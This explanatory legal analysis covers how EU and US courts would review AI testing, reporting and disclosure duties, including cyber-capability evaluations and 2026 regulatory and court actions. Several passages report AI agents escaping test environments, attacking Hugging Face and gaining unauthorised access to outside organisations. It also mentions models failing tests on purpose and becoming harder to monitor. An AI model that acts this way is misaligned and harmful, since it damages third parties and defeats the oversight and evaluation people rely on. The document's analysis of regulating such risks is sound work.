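| Written quiz about hacking | €5,000 | 10 | Unsuitable |
| Search for flaws with strong hints | €20,000 | 30 | On the frontier |
| Attack on a copy of a company network | €100,000 | 60 | On the frontier |
| Attack on an outdated network | €150,000 | 50 | Unnecessary, because the €100,000 test reveals more for less |
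| Attacks on hundreds of realistic networks | €2 million | 65 | On the frontier |

Of the three remaining tests, the most expensive costs 100 times as much as the cheapest. The largest costs €1.9 million more than the €100,000 test but adds only five points. Requiring that extra spending may be excessive for a model that few people use, but reasonable for one that could disable a hospital.

At the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues would consider the latest estimate of the model's risk, how certain that estimate is, and the developer's size. They would give less weight to constraints a company creates for itself, so a developer that schedules a release two weeks after training ends would have little basis for objecting that a three-week test is too slow.

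### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues apply their method to the danger that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing sets of tests.

HonestCyberEval is cheap and easy to run, and it shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably could not carry out a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could, because real attackers get no such hints.

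BountyBench tests models under conditions closer to those in which security experts work, and it covers more stages of an attack. It can therefore show where a model fails, and its scores are less likely to fall near zero or the maximum. But it takes more work and computing power, because the developer has to set up and coordinate several computer systems.

CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and requires the model to find and exploit them from start to finish. It appears to be the most expensive of the three, but more tasks make the result more reliable. If a model solves half of 40 tasks, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to 47 to 53 percent.

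HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all pass the necessity step, because each is the cheapest way to get some level of information. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and move to one of the other two only if there are signs of higher risk. The Code of Practice also provides for more extensive tests depending on the results of lighter ones, so a developer could object if the AI Office demanded the most expensive test without a reason.

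This escalation suits a model that has only just crossed the compute threshold. It would save little testing for the leading models of late 2026, because agents that have already broken into real companies have shown more capability than a screening test can. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have brought out the model's full ability and the model has not failed on purpose.

### What the method leaves open

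Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much information makes a test suitable, or how to decide whether two tests are equally effective. One test might be better at measuring a model's ability to find flaws and another at measuring its ability to exploit them, and no single score captures both. Researchers also need to make good tests cheaper and less intrusive. They therefore want anyone who develops a test to record its burden and effectiveness and compare them with those of other tests.

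Until that happens, the necessity step will mostly eliminate wasteful tests. The regulator can also influence the result by choosing how much certainty to require. Lerche's warning about broadly defined aims applies here, because a regulator that insists on near certainty can make the most expensive test look necessary.

The real limit on testing would have to come from balancing, but the Court of Justice usually skips that step, and Mougan and colleagues would reject a test only if the imbalance were manifest. They also weigh precaution heavily, which favours more testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. A developer therefore has a better chance of challenging a required test if it can propose a cheaper one and show with data that it reveals as much as the original.

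### How judges would review a demand

The classic case on technical decisions is TU München (1991). The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and sought the customs duty exemption for scientific instruments. The exemption did not apply if a European company made an instrument of equivalent scientific value, and the Commission decided that one did. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion in complex technical evaluations, but held that this discretion makes procedural safeguards more important. The Commission must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, let the person affected comment, and give adequate reasons.

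The decision failed on all three points. Nothing showed that the Commission's experts knew the scientific fields in which the university used the microscope. The university had no chance to explain what it needed, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. The Court did not have to decide which microscope was better, and it would probably treat a dispute about whether BountyBench is as informative as CyberGym the same way.

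However, in Tetra Laval (2005), a merger case that the Commission lost, the Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion drawn from it.

If the AI Office orders a developer to run CyberGym, it should be able to show which danger it had in mind, what earlier tests had found, why they were not enough, and what it knew about the cost. If the developer had offered a cheaper test, the Office should explain why it rejected the offer. A demand copied from a letter to a larger company would be vulnerable to legal challenge, even if the test was a sensible choice.

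Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Before demanding access to a model, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but Article 92 does not require one. The Commission would be wise to hold one anyway, because a developer that never had a chance to comment could rely on the microscope case.

The Court reviews fines most strictly. It has unlimited jurisdiction over them, so judges can replace the Commission's amount with a lower or higher one.

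### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Attention then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about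 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), they could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December the Commission had announced no proceedings.

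### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Before reviewing proportionality, a court would have to decide whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that has not been released. Article 2(8) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Read literally, these provisions leave an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model outside the Act, however much damage it does. Lawmakers kept the exemption when they amended the Act in early July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

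The exemption does not protect a model that is already on the market, so much depends on whether the agents were running on released models. For unreleased models, the Commission's best argument is that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training ends, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend to ignore models until their release. The companies could answer that Article 55 covers development risks only once a model is on the market, when its developer must account for how it was built.

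The Commission could also argue from internal use. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it explained that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company whose engineers use such a model every day before its release might have to comply. But the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, and a safety test is not ordinary use.

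The Commission might also argue that because the agents reached real companies, this was "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. This argument is weaker, because the developers meant to keep the tests isolated and the attacks were accidents.

The companies probably have the better case if the Commission wants to punish the escapes themselves and the models were never released. EU courts tend to read exceptions narrowly, but they also require a clear legal basis for a penalty. The Commission has a stronger case if it asks whether a developer that sells a similar model in the EU learned from the escape and corrected its assessment of that model's risks.

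### What would be proportionate in these cases?

If the Act applies, the requests for information would almost certainly survive review. The companies should already have records of the incidents, and the questions relate directly to how well the companies control their models.

An evaluation would need more justification, especially if the Commission asked for a copy of the weights. The incidents raise doubts about whether the companies can contain their agents. Evaluators could test this by running the model, with its usual tools, in a replica of the test environment on the company's computers. Copying the weights elsewhere would create another chance for theft, so the Commission would have to explain what it could learn only from a copy.

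Withdrawing a model from the market would be the hardest measure to defend, since the attacks happened during testing and withdrawal would mainly affect customers. The Commission could instead accept binding commitments to stronger isolation and outside checks. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask EU leaders to support enforcement up to fines and market removal. They also argue that the EU must be able to verify what companies report about their compute and test results. This is a good reason for independent evaluations, but withdrawal would require evidence that the model on sale is dangerous and that milder measures would not contain the danger.

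## What do US courts use in place of a proportionality test?

US courts first decide what kind of right a law affects, which determines how strictly they review it. They would almost always uphold a duty on AI developers if they treated it as economic regulation, but might strike it down if they treated it as a restriction on speech. Judges weigh burdens against benefits more openly when a state law hampers trade between states. They also expect federal agencies to consider costs, and a few statutes contain a necessity test.

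### Three levels of review

US courts review most economic rules under their most lenient standard, rational basis review, which requires only that a law have a legitimate aim and some rational connection to that aim. In Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court accepted that the law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases" but left the legislature to weigh the advantages and disadvantages. The chess firm that defeats a weekly safety reporting requirement under full proportionality review would probably lose under this standard, because lawmakers could have thought it simpler to make everyone report.

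Courts give speech more protection. As the Supreme Court restated in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a law that targets speech because of its content is presumptively unconstitutional and faces strict scrutiny. A law that affects speech without regard to its content usually faces intermediate scrutiny, because it is less likely to drive particular ideas out of public debate.

| Level | Typical use | What the law needs | Closest EU equivalent |
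|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Economic rules | A legitimate aim and a conceivable rational link to it | The "manifestly inappropriate" standard, but without the duty to show what lawmakers knew |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral speech rules | An important aim, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Suitability and a loose form of necessity |
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based speech rules; racial classifications | A compelling aim and narrow tailoring, usually the least restrictive means | Suitability and strict necessity |

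None of these levels of scrutiny ends with a separate balancing step. Strict scrutiny requires a more important aim than rational basis review, but once a court finds the aim compelling and the law narrowly tailored, it does not ask whether the burden is still too great.

The level of scrutiny often decides the case. When Texas required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, a trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. An appeals court applied rational basis review and let it stand. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it.

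The same could happen to an AI rule. Suppose a state requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety report every quarter. If a court treats this as economic regulation, the state wins easily, because lawmakers could rationally believe that large models are more dangerous and that publicity makes companies careful. The rule would survive even though it misses DeepSeek's V3, a very capable model that took only about 3 percent of that compute, because lawmakers may address just part of a problem.

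If the court instead treats the report as speech that the state compels because of its content, the developer has two good arguments. A confidential report to a state office would inform the regulator without forcing the company to speak publicly, and the exemption for models like V3 casts doubt on how seriously the state takes the danger. The state would answer that only publication lets customers and outside researchers check the company's claims, but it would have to prove this. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have a good chance of winning because it would not have to choose the least restrictive rule. Courts use three standards for compelled disclosure, so a developer cannot assume that strict scrutiny will apply.

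### How much evidence each level requires

The Supreme Court held in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993) that under rational basis review, lawmakers may rely on rational speculation without data, and the challenger must rule out every conceivable justification. The EU's rule on returning lorries, which failed for lack of evidence, would almost certainly have survived this test.

Strict scrutiny is much less deferential than intermediate scrutiny. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court applied it to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the state defended with psychological studies linking the games to aggression. The Court required California to identify an "actual problem" and show that the games caused it. The studies mostly showed correlation, and the effects they found were small and hard to distinguish from those of other media,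 including cartoons, which the state had left unregulated. The Court refused California's request to defer to its prediction because that kind of deference belongs to intermediate scrutiny.

The TikTok case shows how much more easily the government can rely on predictions under intermediate scrutiny. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the US market. It feared that China could use data on some 170 million American users for blackmail or espionage. The companies replied that China was unlikely to do so. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court gave "substantial deference to the predictive judgment of Congress" and did not require the least restrictive means. Congress did have evidence. As the Federalist Society points out, it knew how much personal information TikTok collected and that China could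 compel companies to hand over data. The remaining uncertainty was whether China would use that power.

A legislature that fears an AI catastrophe is in a similar position, because it can often prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that anyone will use it. Intermediate scrutiny would probably let it act on that evidence. But a state could expect less deference than Congress received, because the justices were reviewing a judgment about a foreign adversary and national security.

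Under strict scrutiny, the evidence needed would depend on the type of danger. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of actual problem Brown requires, at least for a rule about containing agents during tests. A rule about bioweapons would need experiments on how much a model helps untrained people. Unlike the video game studies, these experiments could show causation if a comparison group had only the internet.

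### Should US courts adopt proportionality?

Justice Stephen Breyer reached the opposite conclusion from the video game studies. He argued in dissent that the law was only a modest restriction, since parents could still buy the games for their children, and that judges should defer to elected lawmakers when experts disagree. In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), he also wanted to ask whether a handgun ban burdened gun owners out of proportion to its benefits. The majority rejected this approach, reasoning that a constitutional right offers little protection if judges decide case by case whether it "is really worth insisting upon".

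Several scholars share Breyer's interest in proportionality. Mathews and Stone Sweet, in *All Things in Proportion?*, describe American rights law as a tangle of tests, some based on weighing factors and others on fixed categories. Vicki Jackson, in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* (2015), notes that people often see the US as an outlier on proportionality, but she does not want US courts to adopt it "across the board". The US Constitution gives the test a weaker textual basis than Canada's Charter does, and judges in many courts across a large country can review laws.

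One reason to keep fixed categories is that hundreds of trial judges can block a law, and they would probably disagree more often if each had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a developer's costs. *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* also opposes a move to proportionality. It responds to the legal scholar Jamal Greene, who wants US courts to adopt proportionality openly because it is more sensitive to facts than treating rights as trumps.

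Under a proportionality test, AI developers could challenge wasteful economic duties that US courts now uphold almost automatically, but they would lose some of the advantage they have when a court classifies a duty as a speech rule.

### When a state law burdens the whole country

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this power that state laws affecting such trade are limited even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, discusses how the doctrine might limit state AI laws.

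A state law that favours local businesses over outsiders is usually invalid. For laws that treat both alike, the main test comes from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The Supreme Court held that such a law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, and that courts should consider whether a milder rule would serve the state's interest as well. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California, and a new packing shed would have cost about $200,000, for a crop worth about $700,000. The test combines parts of the necessity and balancing steps but heavily favours the state.

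The advantage grew with the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of certain pork from pigs whose mothers were confined in stalls too small to turn around in. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, the producers conceded that the law burdened farms inside and outside California equally. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states, but the Court rejected this argument.

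The producers also lost under Pike. Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) explains that three justices doubted whether judges should ever weigh burdens outside a state against benefits inside it, but the other six accepted that courts could do so, so a majority kept the test. Five justices thought the producers had described a substantial burden, but only four of those five also accepted the weighing. A future challenger who shows a larger burden could therefore still win.

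A challenge to California's SB 53 on this ground would probably fail. The developer would argue that it trains a model once for the whole country, so California's rules on safety frameworks apply everywhere in practice. The pork producers made much the same argument about their farms. SB 53 also does not protect Californian companies from out-of-state competitors, since many of the leading developers it burdens are based in California.

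The cost is also small. A developer with revenue of $500 million that spent $2 million a year on compliance would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue. The packing shed would have cost the cantaloupe grower nearly 29 percent of the value of a crop.

The developer's better argument concerns conflicts between state laws. California's deadline for incident reports is longer than those of New York and Illinois, but a company that reports to all three within 72 hours meets every deadline. The argument would be much stronger if one state required developers to publish a test result and another forbade it. A developer could also point out that courts applying Pike weigh local benefits, while most victims of a nationwide catastrophe would live outside the state defending its law. But more than a tenth of Americans live in California, so even its share of a very large loss could justify a modest duty.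 The Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, could make the same arguments.

### What federal agencies must show

US courts review federal agencies' decisions more closely than economic laws passed by Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice the agency must give reasons that fit its evidence.

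The leading case, Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), concerned a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency withdrew the rule after learning that most manufacturers would install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency can therefore lose for ignoring an obvious alternative, even if there were good reasons to reject that alternative.

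US courts can also require an agency to consider cost. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), a statute allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants' emissions of hazardous pollutants if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided, without considering cost, that it was. It later estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and produce $4 million to $6 million a year in direct benefits that it could measure, which is at least $1,600 of cost for every dollar of those benefits. The agency also expected much larger side benefits from cleaner air. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, but did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis. The Court based its ruling on the word "appropriate", so a statute that tells an agency to ignore cost would lead to a different result.

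Courts also check whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims. They usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact and to its predictions, especially on difficult scientific questions.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) against a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, and in Biden v. Nebraska (2023) against the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. In February 2026, it held in Learning Resources v. Trump that a law on economic emergencies does not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices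 in the majority applied the doctrine to the president's emergency powers, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

### A federal compute-reporting rule

Suppose the Commerce Department required every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report its compute, security measures and test results each quarter. The department proposed a similar rule in September 2024 but never adopted it. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence and lets it collect information "necessary or appropriate" for that purpose.

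A developer would probably begin by challenging the department's reading of the statute. After Loper Bright, the department could not win just by showing that its reading was reasonable. It would have to persuade the judges that information about AI models helps the government manage the defence industry. That is plausible for information about whether a model can find flaws in military software, but less so for information about whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

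The major questions doctrine should not be an obstacle to the reporting rule. If ten companies each filed four reports a year and spent 250 hours on each, the rule would take 10,000 hours a year, or $1.5 million at $150 an hour, far less than the $430 billion of student debt. A rule that let the department forbid a training run would be far more vulnerable under the doctrine, unless a statute clearly gave the department that power. Export controls have their own statute.

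The department would then have to explain to developers why it chose 10^26 FLOP when smaller models can be dangerous, and why it could not use the reports that companies already send to California. The second question resembles the one about airbags. The department could answer that the state reports lack the information it needs, but it must give that answer when it adopts the rule, because courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. If the department also estimated the hours compliance would take and responded to the main objections, the rule would probably survive.

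### Statutes with a necessity test

Congress sometimes writes a necessity test into a statute. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon may exclude a company from sensitive military systems as a "supply chain risk", but the secretary must first determine in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lawfare notes that the section gives the company no notice and no chance to respond, which makes these written findings an important safeguard. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 contains the same condition on less intrusive measures.

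In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two contractual limits that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, which reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in California considered the designation under § 3252. In March, an order from the Northern District of California (2026) blocked it, partly because the Pentagon had not considered less intrusive measures. In August, the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set it aside. The Pentagon had repeated the statute's wording in its documents but discussed no alternatives. Hegseth had also sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none contained the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires.

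Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had an obvious alternative, which was to remove Claude through its normal purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that the original risk memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary rules appeared to cover subcontractors too. She also applied State Farm and found that the Pentagon had probably ignored an important part of the problem. Her ruling also rested on findings that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a risk and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech.

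In September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one. On less intrusive measures, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude in detail, with the delay, expense and uncertainty this would involve. The EU's General Court reasoned similarly about the user threshold in Amazon's case.

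The two rulings differ partly because § 4713 defines a supply chain risk more broadly than § 3252, covering manipulation by "any person" rather than by an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Both statutes set the same condition on less intrusive measures, so the definitions do not explain why the courts treated those measures differently. Lin looked for evidence that the Pentagon had considered alternatives, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted a practical reason for rejecting one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, stresses the "more deference" that the majority gave to national security assessments.

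Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it does, it might decide the case on the definition of a supply chain risk, the only issue that divided the panel, without settling how seriously an agency must look for a milder measure.

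## Do laws that make developers publish safety information violate free speech?

Most of these laws probably do not violate free speech. US courts treat a duty to publish as a regulation of speech, but they usually uphold it when it requires a company to state facts about its own products or operations. They often strike it down when it requires an opinion on a disputed subject. Requirements to report incidents to the state therefore look safe, and requirements to publish safety frameworks have a good chance of being upheld. Requirements to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the most likely to be struck down. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes developers describe their training data. The developer xAI has appealed, and the outcome could change these odds.

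### Three standards

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. In Wooley v. Maynard (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on a licence plate. Companies have this right too, and it extends to facts they would rather not state. A law that orders a developer to publish a safety report dictates what the developer says, so courts start from strict scrutiny. The state can get a more lenient standard by showing that the report is commercial speech. That category centres on offers to sell something, and judges disagree about how much else it includes.

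Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the wording of the three standards.

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates the content of noncommercial speech | The law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests" |
| Central Hudson (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | The interest is "substantial", and the law "directly advances" it and is not more extensive than necessary |
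| Zauderer | Commercial speech, if the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The duty is "reasonably related" to a substantial interest and not "unjustified or unduly burdensome" |

Courts usually uphold laws under the Zauderer standard but rarely do so under strict scrutiny. The standard comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding it. Some judges think the standard applies only when a disclosure corrects a misleading advertisement, but most courts apply it more widely.

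### How the lenient standard narrowed

Courts used to review most factual disclosure duties on businesses under Zauderer, but this became harder after NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, including those run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

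Lower courts then had to decide how controversial a required disclosure could be. In CTIA v. Berkeley (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered a Berkeley rule that made shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges upheld the rule even though people disagreed about the danger, because it did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute.

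Later panels of the same court were stricter. They rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the risk. A law that made AI developers print a warning about mass death would probably fail too, because experts disagree at least as much about that risk.

In two cases from 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that the required reports were not commercial speech. The law in X Corp. v. Bonta made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Whether a company has such a definition is a factual question, but the judges thought that the law made companies restate their policies in the state's terms and so implicitly give an opinion on how to moderate controversial content. They applied strict scrutiny, though they suggested that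 a state could require a platform to disclose its existing policies.

The law in NetChoice v. Bonta made online businesses report how their services might harm children. The state argued that the First Amendment did not apply to these reports because they were confidential. The judges disagreed. They applied strict scrutiny again because the law made businesses act as censors for the state by requiring their opinion on which content was harmful.

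A developer challenging a duty to assess catastrophic risks would cite NetChoice first because, like the companies in that case, it would have to predict how its product might hurt people. The state would reply that the harm in NetChoice came from what children read and watched, which differs from the harm a model causes by helping someone attack a power grid. It would add that asking a developer about that second kind of harm does not make the developer a censor.

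### Reports to a regulator

If every report to a regulator triggered strict scrutiny, courts could strike down much ordinary regulation. Judge Lucy Koh considered this problem for the Ninth Circuit in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The case concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on drugs that cost at least $100 a month and have risen in price by 10 percent or more in a year. Companies must disclose costs, revenue and profit, and explain the increase. The state publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure.

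The drug companies' trade association wanted strict scrutiny for all such reports unless they qualified as commercial speech. Koh pointed out that companies already have to report chemical use to the Environmental Protection Agency, executive pay to the financial regulator, and medical device injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. Koh preferred the approach of two other appeals courts, which apply strict scrutiny only if the government makes someone state a political or ideological opinion. In Koh's view, this approach would have led to the same results in X Corp. and NetChoice.

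The panel did not have to adopt that approach. It found that the Oregon reports were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular products, and it upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, because he considered an explanation of pricing strategy noncommercial speech.

The association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The first question in the petition, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, is whether a reporting duty passes intermediate scrutiny whenever it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. If the Court answers no, states will need a better justification for AI reporting duties than the gap between what developers know and what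 the public knows.

### Emissions are facts, climate risks are opinions

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, and its reasoning is the best available guide to how it would treat SB 53. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million in revenue report the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

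| What companies must report | How the court classified it | Standard | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Commercial speech: facts about the company that matter to investors | Intermediate scrutiny | The state may enforce it |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others in the supply chain | Noncommercial speech: other people's conduct | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
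| Financial risks from climate change | Noncommercial speech: subjective judgments | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges comparing data on a company's own emissions to "product warnings in capital markets". They applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer would have been enough. They wanted evidence that reporting works and found it in studies showing that mandatory reporting cuts emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. They rejected California's claim that it was also preventing misleading environmental advertising, because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled anyone.

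The requirement to publish climate risk reports failed partly because companies had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). They also had to say how climate change should affect their strategy, within a framework the state prescribed. Applying strict scrutiny, the judges thought California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly. A direct limit on emissions would cost most companies far more than a report, but it would restrict their speech less, and courts applying strict scrutiny compare only the burden on speech. By the same logic, a judge could strike down a duty to publish an AI risk assessment because the state could have ordered safeguards instead.

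The ruling is preliminary and came from a divided panel. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the duty to report other companies' emissions.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop them. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, whether any of it is copyrighted or personal, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it includes synthetic data. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 but exempts some, such as those used only for security or national defence.

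xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025. (It now calls itself SpaceXAI.) It argued that the law compelled speech, destroyed trade secrets and was too vague to follow. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement while the case is decided. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish summaries instead, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

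Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces most of his reasoning on speech and vagueness. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to expose bias in training data and so influence what models say. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that the statute itself did not mention bias. People could have ordinary reasons to want the information. Someone who plans to ask a model medical questions, for example, might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products.

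Bernal then chose Central Hudson over Zauderer, the other lenient standard. The summaries seemed factual and uncontroversial, which would suit Zauderer, but the Supreme Court has made little use of that standard outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 has nothing to do with advertising.

Under that standard, xAI argued that the summaries might be useless to consumers. Bernal thought this "strains credulity" but left open whether later evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law requires more than necessary. The choice of standard could therefore matter later in the case. For example, a buyer may care where the data came from but not when the developer first used it, and Central Hudson gives xAI more room to challenge the disclosure of that date separately. Bernal concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood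 of success an injunction requires.

The vagueness claim did not succeed either. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the word throughout its complaint without difficulty. The list of topics also makes "high-level summary" clearer. Bernal left some questions for later, including whether "training" data means the same as "development" data.

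### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It had already set out its theory in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with the Supreme Court in the drug-price case. It argues there that Zauderer covers only corrections to misleading advertisements, and that Central Hudson covers only limits on what a company has chosen to say. If a company has said nothing, xAI argues, a law that makes it speak should face strict scrutiny.

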